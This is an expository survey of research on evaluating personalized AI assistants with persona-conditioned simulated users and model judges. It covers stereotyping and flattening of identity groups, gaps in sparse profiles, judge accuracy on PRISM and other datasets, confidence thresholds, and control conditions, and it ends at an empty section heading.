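A low caricature score doesn't rule out stereotypes. When asked to write as a woman, with no topic given, GPT-4 wrote a comment praising a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier. Cheng and colleagues found other gender stereotypes in the simulated women's comments, yet these comments scored low. The method measures how much the persona displaces the topic, so a stereotyped comment can score low if it stays on topic. The scores are for GPT-4 in 2023, but a developer can repeat the procedure with any current model.

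### Measuring flattening

To measure flattening, researchers need answers from many real members of a group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. They put the same open questions to these people and to four models told to speak as a member of each group. The questions covered the experience of belonging to the group, politics, and whether a message was offensive. For each group and question, they collected 100 answers from people and 100 from each model.

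They measured variety in four ways: the share of words and phrases in an answer that few other answers contained, the average distance between the embeddings of two answers, the total spread of the embeddings, and the number of different positions on a five-point scale. All four models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure and for nearly every group. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five positions. Asked what it is like to be nonbinary, the models repeatedly mentioned other people ignoring their pronouns, whereas one human participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they".

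Wang and colleagues trace this to training, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely next words and so leads it to favor a common answer over a range of less common ones. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not solve the problem. At the highest setting tested, GPT-4 wrote gibberish and still varied less than people on three of the four measures. The experiments date from the summer of 2023, and the researchers limit their explanation to models trained in this way, so newer training methods may change the result.

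Some flattening is also a reasonable response to a thin persona. A simulator that picks the bird park for every traveler with Ana's profile predicts individual choices as well as the profile allows, but its identical answers badly misrepresent the group. Developers may therefore need one simulator to predict Ana's choice and another to estimate how opinion divides among travelers like her.

In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the models spoke like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them. They also asked people to answer as a member of a group they did not belong to. On questions about experience and politics, the models' answers as nonbinary people and people with impaired vision were often closer to these imitations than to group members' own answers. For example, when GPT-4 gave its opinion on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned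 being unable to see images of the crowds at the border.

This effect disappeared on the narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, but Wang and colleagues explain that the assigned identity hardly changed the answers to these tasks at all. Persona-conditioned judges also have a narrow task, and if a judge avoids imitating outsiders only because it gives everyone the same verdict, it isn't personalizing anything.

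### How models fill the gaps in a profile

A persona can be free of stereotypes and still leave gaps for another model to fill. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how assistants fill such gaps. They gave 12 models three facts about a user, for example that she is a software engineer, went rock climbing at the weekend, and has a cat that knocked over her coffee. The models then wrote six things for or about the user, including a gift suggestion, a dating profile and a description of the user's apartment. Across 150 users, this produced 143,616 claims.

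Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models, sorted every claim by whether it repeated a fact, extended a fact by one sensible step, rested on a stereotype, or had no basis. The researchers compared its labels with those of a person who labeled 400 claims without seeing the model's labels, and kappa was 0.86. On average, 10.5% of an assistant's claims rested on stereotypes and 31.1% had no basis, so 41.6% lacked adequate support. The lowest total for any assistant was 35.1%. A claim counts as unsupported even if it happens to be true, because the assistant lacked adequate evidence for it.

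The share of unsupported claims depended on how much the task left open. For birthday gifts, where the facts can suggest an answer, such as a chalk bag for a climber, 27.0% of claims lacked support. For the apartment, 57.8% did, and stereotypes were most common there. Several assistants could probably have guessed, without asking, that the engineer wanted a modern, functional, minimalist home. The models guessed far less when asked directly what they could infer from the three facts than when asked to write something personal. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these direct inferences incorrect.

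Sun and colleagues tested assistants, not simulated users, but a model playing a user is in much the same position when the conversation turns to something its persona doesn't cover. For example, if the persona mentions only climbing and a cat, and the assistant asks what kind of sofa the user would like, the model still has to give some answer.

### When the persona and the assistant share a stereotype

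The worst case is when a simulated user and an assistant make the same guess about a missing preference. Suppose 100 real software engineers want help furnishing an apartment, and 40 of them like the minimalist style. One assistant recommends minimalist furniture to everyone because of their occupation, which satisfies those 40. Another asks each person what they like before recommending anything. It satisfies 85 and misunderstands the other 15.

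Now suppose a developer has a model write 100 personas of software engineers, and the model makes 90 of them prefer minimalism. The guessing assistant satisfies those 90. The asking assistant still satisfies 85, because it misunderstands people as often as before. The developer picks the guessing assistant, which would disappoint 60 of 100 real customers.

Checking the judge would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the personas it received. The guessing assistant would also do well if the personas said nothing about furniture and the model playing the engineers made up their taste.

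The design of Sun and colleagues' benchmark suggests a partial remedy. A third of their users fit a common stereotype, a third contradict one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and a third are neutral. If the developer in the example makes half of the engineers minimalists and gives the other half different tastes, the guessing assistant falls to 50 while the asking assistant stays at 85. The two assistants are again ranked correctly, although real users would have given the guessing assistant 40. A balanced set of personas can expose an assistant that relies on stereotypes, but the developer can't use it to predict how many real customers will be satisfied.

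### Whether more detail helps

Two papers from 2025 appear to disagree about whether longer personas, which leave fewer gaps, make models guess less.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that more detailed personas produce better simulations. They had DeepSeek-V3 play personas and answer a 120-question personality test. In one experiment, they cut five model-written personas down to little more than age, gender and occupation, then ran the test 300 times on both the short and full versions. Scores from the full versions varied less from run to run, and a program sorted them by persona much more accurately, scoring 0.98 instead of 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

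In their second experiment, Bai and colleagues compared groups of 600 personas with real people. Human personality changes with age in fairly regular ways, and they measured how far the simulated age curves were from the human ones across five traits. The distance was 70.25 for personas the model built on census data. Telling the model to answer honestly, even if the answer was negative, reduced this to 63.45. When the model wrote each persona as a novelist would, in at least 2,000 words, the distance fell to 51.21. Using Wikidata profiles of literary characters created by human authors reduced it to 23.75.

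Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from about a million personas generated with six models. They built the personas in four stages, each with more model-written content than the last. The first contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from the census. For the second, a model chose traits such as income and occupation from fixed lists. The third added the model's open-ended answers on politics and leisure, and the fourth was a description the model wrote freely. Models then voted as these personas in American presidential elections. With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and voter, the census-only personas came closest to the actual 2024 result, while the Democrats won every state with the freely written descriptions.

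The same drift appeared for the elections of 2016 and 2020, and when one model wrote the personas and another cast the votes. Tastes also shifted. As the share of model-written text grew, more personas preferred an expensive green car to a cheap polluting one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare these choices with, so the results show a shift but not how far the personas' tastes were from real people's. The free descriptions were also more cheerful, with many mentions of pride, family and community and few of hardship.

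The two teams mostly measured different things. The 300 repeated tests show that a detailed persona gives steadier answers, but such a persona can still be consistently wrong. Bai and colleagues' comparison with real people had no group with only census facts, so it doesn't show whether model-written detail is better than none. Li and colleagues did make that comparison and found that the detail did harm. They didn't test profiles of human-written characters, which gave Bai and colleagues their best result. Both teams noticed a bias that Bai and colleagues call "overly positive". The standard personas in Bai and colleagues' study were too agreeable, too conscientious and not anxious enough.

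The novelist's personas are harder to reconcile with the findings of Li and colleagues. These personas contained more model-written text than the standard ones but came closer to human personality. The improvement was uneven, and for extraversion the distance from the human curve grew from 21 to 31. The instructions asked for fears, memories and an inner life, so the improvement may come from a less cheerful tone rather than the added detail. A test that varied length, tone and authorship separately could settle this, but neither team ran one.

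Personas written by people aren't always good either. DeepSeek-V3's training data may have included the literary characters, in which case the model had more information about them than their profiles gave. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also tested personas written by ordinary people, in simulations of two American opinion surveys. They measured the distance between simulated and real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. In one survey, the human-written personas scored 0.35, about the same as the 0.36 for personas based on Bluesky posts. In the other, they did much worse, at 0.58 against 0.34.

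Whether a persona's details are true of the user probably matters more to a developer than how many there are. If the developer knows only Ana's age and country, asking a model to add hobbies makes her more vivid but adds no information about her. A line about photographing birds, taken from her own messages, does add information. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested whether such a line helps a model predict which of two answers a particular person would prefer.

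## How well a judge with a persona predicts one person's choice

The most direct way to find out whether a persona helps is to test it on choices that real people have already made. Researchers give a judge a question, two answers, and a profile of someone who compared them, but not that person's choice. They then count how often the judge picks the same answer as the person. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

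The order of the answers can affect which one the judge picks. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), gpt-6-luna chose between answers on behalf of students with written profiles. It judged each pair in four versions, which varied which answer came first and which was labeled A. It picked the same answer all four times in only 54% to 55% of pairs. When it would otherwise have been equally likely to pick either answer, it had a 56% to 62% chance of picking the one shown first. Researchers usually shuffle the order so that this preference for the first answer doesn't consistently raise or lower the judge's score.

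### Four datasets and four models

Dong and colleagues tested this in 2024, and their results shaped later work. Earlier research had found that model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time on the general quality of answers. Many projects assumed that such judges would also be reliable with a persona.

Of the four datasets in the test, only PRISM records people choosing between answers from AI models. Dong and colleagues used about 1,000 of its pairs of answers to opening messages. They dropped pairs in which the participant had scored the two answers within 10 points of each other, as well as answers that refused the request or came from the judge model itself. The persona consisted of nine facts about the participant, such as age, religion and employment, and left out what the participant had written about their values.

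In OpinionQA, which draws on surveys by the Pew Research Center, the judge predicts how an American answered a question with two options. The profile includes the person's party and ideology. In Empathetic Conversations, the judge picks the short essay that the person in the profile wrote in reaction to upsetting news articles. The task in the last dataset is similar but uses Reddit posts.

The table shows how often each judge was right.

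| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Command R+ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 79.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| PRISM | 65.6% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | 56.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 52.9% | 50.7% | 54.1% | 59.1% |

Scores are high on the Reddit posts because the task is closer to matching text than to predicting a preference. Other researchers built that dataset to test whether models can infer personal facts from what people write, so the posts are full of clues. Someone who remembers coming home from school to watch *Twin Peaks*, which aired in 1990 and 1991, is probably in their late forties. A judge given the person's age only has to match it to the post. Without the Reddit posts, GPT-4's average falls from 72.5% to 65.1%.

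In Empathetic Conversations, by contrast, the articles were so distressing that most people reacted similarly, and the essays contain little that distinguishes one author from another. When Dong and colleagues let the judges declare a tie, GPT-4 scored only 41.7% on this dataset, against 33% for guessing, because the models rarely declared one.

### When the persona lacks the relevant facts

Dong and colleagues blame much of the error on persona sparsity. Their example is a profile that identifies someone as a doctor but gives no hint of their favorite drink.

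They tested this explanation by removing facts from the profiles. By their combined counts for OpinionQA, GPT-4 was right 63.4% of the time with the full profile, 61.2% with only education, location and ethnicity, and 58.8% with only religion. Accuracy fell only a little, considering how much of the profile was removed.

On PRISM, GPT-4 scored 72.7% both with all nine facts and with religion alone, while Command R+ fell from 71.9% to 67.1%. Dong and colleagues explain the small effect by saying that in many PRISM pairs, one answer is so much better that almost anyone would choose it. A judge can get such a pair right without knowing anything about the participant.

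Adding facts fixes persona sparsity only if the facts are relevant to the choice. In the task from *Is He Extroverted?* (2026), models read about a choice someone faces and name the relevant facts missing from the persona.

Adding irrelevant facts to a persona can make predictions less accurate. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) used personas to make predictions about online advertising. With one wording of the instructions, the average error was 24.9 for a basic persona, 26.1 after the researchers added personality and the date and time, and 37.7 after they also added occupation. In *Aplaud* (2026), by contrast, personal facts helped. Its profiles combined demographics with a person's answers to the ten survey questions that revealed most about them, and every method tested became less accurate without the profile. These methods predicted answers to other survey questions,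 so the profile was much more relevant to the task than occupation was to the advertising predictions. Long surveys and interviews can supply more of these relevant facts.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

If a judge reports low certainty when a profile contains too little information, a developer can ignore its verdict in those cases. Dong and colleagues asked each judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 along with its choice, and used 80 as the threshold for a confident verdict. The instructions told judges to give scores above 80 only when the profile gave direct and explicit evidence.

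GPT-4 was right more often when it stated high confidence in its answer. On PRISM, it was right in 108 of 120 confident cases (90%) and 612 of the other 871 (70%). On OpinionQA, it was right in 80% of the confident cases and 60% of the rest.

The confidence threshold reduces coverage, the share of cases that pass it, to 12% on PRISM (120 of 991) and 16% on OpinionQA. On Empathetic Conversations, only 4 of GPT-4's 506 predictions passed. A developer who wants 1,000 verdicts above the threshold on pairs like those in PRISM would need more than 8,000 pairs. The threshold also excluded 612 of GPT-4's 720 correct predictions on PRISM.

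The same confidence threshold gives different results with different models. Llama 3's confidence met the threshold in 76% of the PRISM cases, and it was right in 75% of those. GPT-3.5 was right 57% of the time on OpinionQA whether or not its confidence met the threshold, while Command R+ met it on only 2 of 3,015 answers. A developer who changes the judge model has to set a new threshold, and needs data on real people's choices to do that properly.

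The cases above the threshold may also be the wrong ones for testing personalization. When Dong and colleagues reduced the PRISM profiles to religion, GPT-4 was still confident in 92 cases and right in 81. Religion can hardly have been direct evidence about 92 ordinary pairs of answers, so GPT-4 was probably confident because one answer was plainly better, whatever the instructions said about the profile. If so, the threshold drops many of the pairs in which both answers are good and the choice depends on the person.

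OpinionQA has no better or worse answers in this sense, and confidence there did depend on the profile. The number of confident cases fell from 480 with the full profile to 239 with three facts and 10 with religion alone.

Dong and colleagues recommend giving priority to confident cases when comparing methods of personalization, but this can favor the assistant that users like less. Suppose a developer compares an ordinary assistant with a personalized one on 1,000 requests. In 120 of them, one assistant makes an obvious blunder, and 70 of these blunders come from the personalized assistant. In the other 880, both answers are sound, and users prefer the personalized one 60% of the time. Overall, users prefer the personalized assistant in 578 cases. But if the judge is confident only about the blunders and the developer counts only those cases, the personalized assistant wins just 50 of 120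 and is rejected. It is safer to use the judge's certainty to decide which cases need a real user's verdict than to exclude uncertain cases from the final score.

### Strangers with the same profile

A score of 63% may be about the best anyone could achieve with the same information. To test this, Dong and colleagues recruited 30 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them 300 of the OpinionQA cases. Three people judged each case from the profile, with the same instructions as the model.

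The majority vote of the three annotators was right in 63.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 62.3%, a difference of three cases. A single annotator was right 59.6% of the time on average. The similar scores suggest that the profile, rather than GPT-4's ability to interpret it, was the main limit on accuracy.

Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 beat the humans on confident cases, with 79.2% (38 of 48) against 71.4% (30 of 42). GPT-4 and the humans each chose their own confident cases, and with so few cases, the gap could easily be due to chance.

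Matching strangers is a modest achievement, because both the strangers and the model were wrong about more than a third of the respondents.

Researchers still check their judges against strangers' guesses. Itzhak and colleagues used model judges to compare coding answers for different kinds of programmer. To check these judges, they had six graduate students choose on behalf of a beginner or an advanced programmer. The students saw 32 comparisons, all with shorter answers and all cases where at least two model judges agreed. Such a check can reveal a judge that badly misreads the persona, but it covers only the easier cases.

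### What the persona adds

The judge may have reached 73% accuracy on PRISM without using the persona, because one answer is plainly better in many of the pairs. Running the same model on the same pairs without the persona would control for this, and only the difference between the two scores can count as evidence of personalization.

Dong and colleagues included this control in an appendix. Without a persona, accuracy was 68.5% on PRISM, 57.5% on OpinionQA and 49.8% on Empathetic Conversations. They attribute the experiment to Command R+, but the scores they list with a persona are GPT-4's. If the control also used GPT-4, the persona added 4.3, 6.0 and 9.3 points. If it used Command R+, the persona added only 3.5, 4.1 and 4.3 points, based on that model's own scores with a persona. Either way, most of the 73% accuracy on PRISM did not depend on information about the participant.

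In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about the user helped o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, on a sample of 15% of PRISM. With no such information, o3 predicted the participant's choice correctly 62.4% of the time. Demographics raised this to 63.3%, the participant's self-description to 63.2%, and their ratings of which qualities they valued to 63.6%. A persona that o3 first inferred itself gave 64.0%, and the participant's stated wishes for how an AI should behave gave 64.2%. Combining the inferred persona with the stated wishes and the ratings gave the best result, 66.2%.

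Each score is an average over five runs, which reduces the randomness from o3's verdicts but not from the sampling of pairs, so differences of a point may mean nothing. The gain of almost four points from the combination is more convincing, and it suggests that what people say they want from an AI predicts their choices better than their demographics do. These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 72.8%, because the two teams selected their pairs differently.

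Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller models on PRISM pairs that other researchers had selected to be difficult and suitable for personalization. Llama 3.1 8B was right 52.6% of the time without demographics and 53.0% with them. A reward model, which scores answers, reached 63.3% after training on the pooled choices of many participants, without information about the individual. The researchers' personalized model, which also used three of the user's past choices, reached 65.3%, or 68.1% when it combined many scores, including some based on similar users. In this test, training on general preferences added more than ten points, and information about the individual added another two to five.

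The control is now fairly common in related work. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compared four kinds of persona with a baseline that had no personal information, using GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict survey answers. The baseline shows how accurately a model can predict by giving the answer most people would give. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) made a similar comparison for models judging search results. Most models gave similar verdicts with and without a persona, so the persona could have improved them only slightly.

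### When the right answer is not a person's choice

Some newer benchmarks replace the person's choice with a target that is easier to obtain. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions that real people posted online, each with a list of what the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and another that avoided it. The judge has to pick the answer that covered the list.

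The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which scored between 72.4% and 75.9% in the three subject areas. GPT-5.1 scored between 65.5% and 70.9%. Ma and colleagues cite the 75.9% as evidence that current models struggle with personalization, but that judge had no information about the user. They left the profiles out of the main test because adding them made the standard judges less accurate.

A judge that knows nothing about a user can still be right about that user's needs three times out of four. Ma and colleagues explain that personal needs overlap with what anybody would want. One user, for example, had a problem at work and needed advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would expect a good answer to include.

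The answers in each pair also differ in more than how well they fit the user's needs. In one subject area, human annotators gave the matching answers an average helpfulness rating of 4.97 out of 5 and the non-matching answers 4.30. A simple program that looked only at the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the matching answer up to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone doesn't solve the benchmark, and rewording the answers hardly changed the reward models' accuracy, which supports their conclusion. But 65% is well above chance, so the 75.9% can't be read as a measure of how well a judge understands individuals.

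When the judge received the user's list of needs, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the task is solvable with the right information. But Gemini wrote the answers from that same list, and nobody asked the users to compare them, so the users might have chosen differently.

Each profile in this benchmark consists of up to ten of the user's earlier posts. Ma and colleagues trained another model to turn these posts into a list of the user's likely needs. With this list, the judges recovered the accuracy they had lost and often scored higher than they had without a profile. The posts evidently contain some relevant facts, but the judges had trouble extracting them while also comparing two answers.

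Text overlap is another substitute for a person's choice. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a model generate 30 headlines for a news article in a particular writer's style. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was given a description of that style and compared the headlines two at a time in a knockout tournament. It chose correctly 49.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

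"Right" here means that the judge picked the headline with the higher ROUGE score, which counts the words and phrases a headline shares with the one the writer actually used. A writer might well prefer a headline in different words. Another of Zhang and He's results suggests that using ROUGE as the target is part of the problem. They had a larger GPT model rate headlines from 1 to 10. Its ratings had almost no correlation with ROUGE (0.10), yet they placed the writer's real headline among the top five of 30 in 34.7% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. The tournament is good evidence that a small model with a style description can't predict word overlap, but it is weak evidence about human preferences.

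### Stricter controls

A judge with a persona may outperform one without for reasons unrelated to the person described. Adding anyone's profile to the instructions might lead a model to judge more carefully or use the rating scale differently. A stricter control is to give the judge someone else's profile. *PerceptUI* (2026), which simulates people evaluating the design of user interfaces, tested judges with no persona, with another participant's profile and with one generic description for everyone. The generic and mismatched profiles brought only limited gains, as expected if the details of the right person matter.

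He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, applied several controls to the same judges. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with "neutral" as a third option. The judge received one to eight of an annotator's past judgments, some with the annotator's spoken explanation, instead of a written persona. The researchers then tested it on 60 new pairs per annotator and task.

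Without any examples, the judges were right 49.6% of the time on helpfulness and 45.2% on harmlessness, compared with 33% for guessing. With the annotator's own examples, they averaged 51.0% and 48.0%. The best setup that He and colleagues recommend used eight examples with explanations and gained 5.8 and 9.9 points over the same model without examples. Records of the annotators' clicks and reading times were easier to collect but tended to lower accuracy.

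The judges did 4.4 points worse on helpfulness and 2.8 points worse on harmlessness when given other annotators' examples instead of the annotator's own, so they had learned something about the individual. But on average they did not do significantly better than always predicting the annotator's most frequent verdict.

He and colleagues also looked at the cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total. A judge that always predicts the majority gets all of these wrong, and theirs got 36% to 37% right. They take this as proof that the judge captures individual preferences, but the evidence is weak because picking one of the three options at random would get 33% right.

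The judges predicted some people much better than others. On helpfulness, average accuracy ranged from 38.6% for the hardest annotator to 65.5% for the easiest. Some of the hardest annotators may have been inconsistent, but He and colleagues could not check this because they did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice. Accuracy was lower for annotators who often chose "neutral", especially on helpfulness, and for those who often disagreed with the others. This kind of judge is therefore least reliable for people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from a personalized assistant.

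## What model judges reward and users do not

In several projects from 2026, model judges favored personalized answers more than people did, often because the personalization was easy to see. Running more tests can partly average out errors that go in all directions, but when most of the errors go one way, it only makes a developer surer of the wrong result.

### A research assistant tested on simulated users

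Balepur and colleagues built MyScholarQA, a tool that answers research questions with a report drawn from published papers. It first infers a profile from a few papers the researcher picks, made up of short statements about what the researcher knows, how they work and write, whom they write for and what positions they hold. When the researcher asks a question, the tool proposes actions that would change the report, such as adding a section on metrics. Some actions draw on the profile, while generic ones use only the question. The researcher can edit or switch off any of them before the tool writes the report.

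For the first large test, the team built each simulated user from a real computer scientist's papers and a question from an existing benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the user's inferred profile and two lists of actions, one personalized and one generic, and chose the one it judged a better fit for the user. It picked the personalized list in 91.3% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on which of four models had written the lists.

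Five students who had tried an early version had a much less clear preference. They liked about 60% of the personalized actions and about 60% of the generic ones.

The two evaluations differed in more than whether a model or people did the judging. The students rated single actions, the judge compared whole lists, and the team revised the tool in between. The judge also answered an easier question. Its instructions asked which list best matched the profile, and a list written from the profile will nearly always match it better. One of the researchers answered the same question for a sample of cases without seeing the judge's picks, and agreed with it 93.3% of the time. The judge was therefore good at matching lists to profiles, but a good match doesn't show whether the person wants the actions.

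All five students preferred their personalized report to a generic one, but the personalized passages were highlighted, so the students may have known which report was which.

One result of the simulated test did suggest a problem. The judge found that 15.9% to 27.7% of the personalized actions contradicted the question, compared with 6.5% to 10.8% of the generic ones. For example, an action might restrict the search to summarization when the question was about question answering. Conflicts were most common when the author's papers had little to do with the question.

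### What 21 researchers disliked

Balepur and colleagues then held 90-minute interviews with 21 computer scientists who already used similar tools. Participants brought five papers and three questions of their own, and thought aloud as they reviewed their profile, chose actions and rated the reports. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. One author read all 1,044 judgments and labeled the reasons for dissatisfaction. Another checked 60 of them and agreed with 90%.

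The table lists the nine most common complaints. Each percentage is a share of the complaints about that part of the tool.

| Part | Complaint | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Something true of a few papers becomes a general claim about the user | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit of the whole field appears as a personal trait | 12.8% |
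| Profile | A contrast ("you are X, not Y") is wrong | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an action | 22.8% |

Two thirds of the complaints about actions are that they are too narrow or too far from the question, and a tool that follows the profile too closely will cause both problems. Someone who has written three papers on trivia questions may ask about evaluation in general because she wants to read about something else. A judge that only compares the list with her profile will not penalize it for including papers on trivia.

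Balepur and colleagues write that their automatic measures missed all nine problems. This claim seems too strong for two of them. The check for contradictions had found a fault closely related to straying from the question, and another measure had counted how often reports failed to carry out an action.

Other complaints would be very hard to detect from the text. In 13.5% of the complaints about actions, the participant doubted that the tool could do what it proposed. One participant avoided complicated actions until the tool had shown that it understood the basics. Of the complaints about profiles, 8.3% concerned statements that were true of the participant's papers but unimportant to the participant.

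### Why four judges did no better than a fixed answer

Once the team knew what to look for, they tested whether model judges could have predicted the complaints after all. They gave four models the material the user had seen, a definition of one kind of complaint, and six solved examples, then had them predict whether the user had been satisfied. For each output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one picked at random and one as close as possible in style to the disliked output.

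With two liked outputs for every disliked one, a program that always answers "satisfied" is right about 67% of the time. None of the four judges beat this majority-class baseline by a statistically significant margin on any kind of complaint. Giving them fewer examples or leaving out the definitions didn't help.

The baseline of always answering "liked" is hard to beat because a judge has twice as many chances to flag an output wrongly as to flag one correctly. For example, if a user disliked 20 of 60 outputs, a judge might flag 12 of those 20 but also 12 of the 40 that the user liked. It would be right about 12 disliked and 28 liked outputs, or 67% of the total, which only matches the baseline. Yet it would flag disliked outputs twice as often as liked ones, so its kappa would be 0.29, compared with 0 for the baseline.

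A judge can therefore fail to beat the baseline and still have learned something about the users. A test of this size can also miss a modest skill. With 60 cases, a judge would need to get 47 right, or 78%, before luck became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard, and the team set a stricter standard because they ran many tests. The judge in the example would still be a poor tool for a developer, though, because half of its alarms are false.

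Matching the pairs for style probably made the task even harder, because a judge couldn't succeed by spotting clumsy writing. It had to account for how the user saw their own work. Balepur and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many real users' ratings might do this. They tested only one tool, with computer scientists as users, so the same judges might do better on travel plans or emails.

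### Extracting facts from real conversations

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) splits personalization into three stages to find where it goes wrong. The assistant extracts facts about the user from past conversations, chooses those relevant to a new request, and uses them to write an answer. Three paid annotators judged the models' output at each stage.

The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The researchers grouped them by internet address, so some of the "users" may be several people sharing a connection. For comparison, they took simulated conversations from CUPID, PersonaLens and a third dataset, PrefEval. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the facts from all of them.

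To test whether real users differ from one another more than invented ones do, the researchers converted the facts into embeddings and calculated the average distance between users. A larger distance means more variety.

| Dataset | Users | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Synthetic | 0.649 |
| WildChat, unfiltered | Real | 0.656 |
| PrefEval | Synthetic | 0.689 |
| PersonaLens | Synthetic | 0.706 |
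| WildChat, filtered | Real | 0.737 |

The unfiltered real users varied less than the invented users in two of the three synthetic datasets. Many real people use a chatbot only briefly, or only for coding. The researchers selected the 5,000 people in the filtered group partly for being different from one another, so the group's high score is unsurprising. The score shows that a large pool of real users contains a varied subset. The synthetic datasets didn't go through the same selection and might have scored higher if they had.

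Real and synthetic conversations differed more clearly in how often the extracted facts were problematic. The annotators checked 1,983 facts about 77 users and marked each one as plausible, uncertain or unsupported. Compared with the synthetic conversations, an additional 22% of the facts from real ones were problematic. Agreement between the annotators was modest (kappa = 0.314).

GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful facts by cause. In 53.9% of cases, the extracting model had generalized from too little evidence, for example by inferring from one translation request that the user was learning French. In 16.1%, it had attributed details of the task to the user. For example, when one user asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.

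Simulated conversations contain fewer of these traps, so a test built on them will make an assistant's memory look more accurate than it is. But the errors are often easy to repair. The researchers trained a small program on the annotators' verdicts and used it to send doubtful facts back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%.

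### Choosing which facts matter

In the next stage, the annotators and five models judged 3,969 pairs of a fact and a request on whether the fact should influence the answer. The average kappa was 0.426 between two people and 0.597 between two models, but only 0.300 between a model and a person.

Much of the models' agreement with one another comes from errors that several models make in the same direction, but a developer who saw only the agreement would probably trust them. Each annotator judged about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models selected 40% to 60%. More than 60% of the facts that a model selected were irrelevant according to the majority of the annotators.

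Selecting too many facts is enough to keep kappa low, even if the model finds every relevant one. Suppose a person marks 20 of 100 facts as relevant and a model marks 50, including all of the person's 20. They agree on 70 facts and would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.40, the highest value possible when one marks 20 and the other marks 50.

One request was for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and one of the facts about the user was that they are creative. Qwen3-4B, a small model, marked this fact as relevant because the answer could mention how composers use modes. After training on the annotators' decisions, its reasoning was that a basic definition should stay the same whoever asks. People agreed with 27% of the model's selections before this training and 61% after it. Assistants with memory have a similar weakness, which *OP-Bench* (2026) traces partly to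 systems that retrieve stored facts even when none are relevant to the question.

The instructions were to answer "yes" if the fact would change the response in any way at all, including its tone or choice of examples. Some of the gap may exist because the models followed them more literally than the annotators did. The gap may also be larger than it appears. According to a caption in the paper, the annotation screen showed the models' votes for reference, and if the annotators could see these while deciding, they may have moved toward the models' answers.

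### Judging the finished answer

In the last stage, five models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had found relevant, so poor selection of facts could no longer make the answers worse. The annotators compared each answer with a generic one by the same model, without knowing which was which. For each relevant fact, they rated their preference given that fact from 1 (strongly preferred the generic answer) to 5 (strongly preferred the personalized answer).

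In 54.6% of cases, they judged the personalized answer no better than the generic one, including ties. The average rating was 3.18, slightly above the neutral 3, so personalization brought a small benefit overall. Answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, but only a little above neutral. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, personalization made the answers worse.

The same five models also served as judges. The table shows their average rating and how well their ratings correlated with the annotators' average.

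| Judge | Average rating | Spearman's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every judge overrated personalization. Llama did so by far the most, yet had the highest correlation, at 0.376. (In their main text, Zhang and colleagues instead credit the proprietary models, Claude and GPT, with the best results, but Claude's correlation of 0.362 is almost the same as Llama's.) A judge can add a point to every rating without lowering this correlation. Llama would therefore be of some use for deciding which of two personalized answers is better, but if a developer used it to decide whether to personalize at all, it would nearly always favor personalizing.

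The best judges' ratings correlate at about 0.37 with the annotators' average, not far below what we would expect from another human stranger. The three annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another. If a fourth annotator agreed with each of them to the same degree, that person's ratings would correlate at roughly 0.44 with their average.

None of the three annotators was the user, so all of these ratings are third-person judgments. The actual users might have liked the personalized answers more, or found them more intrusive.

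### Personalization that shows

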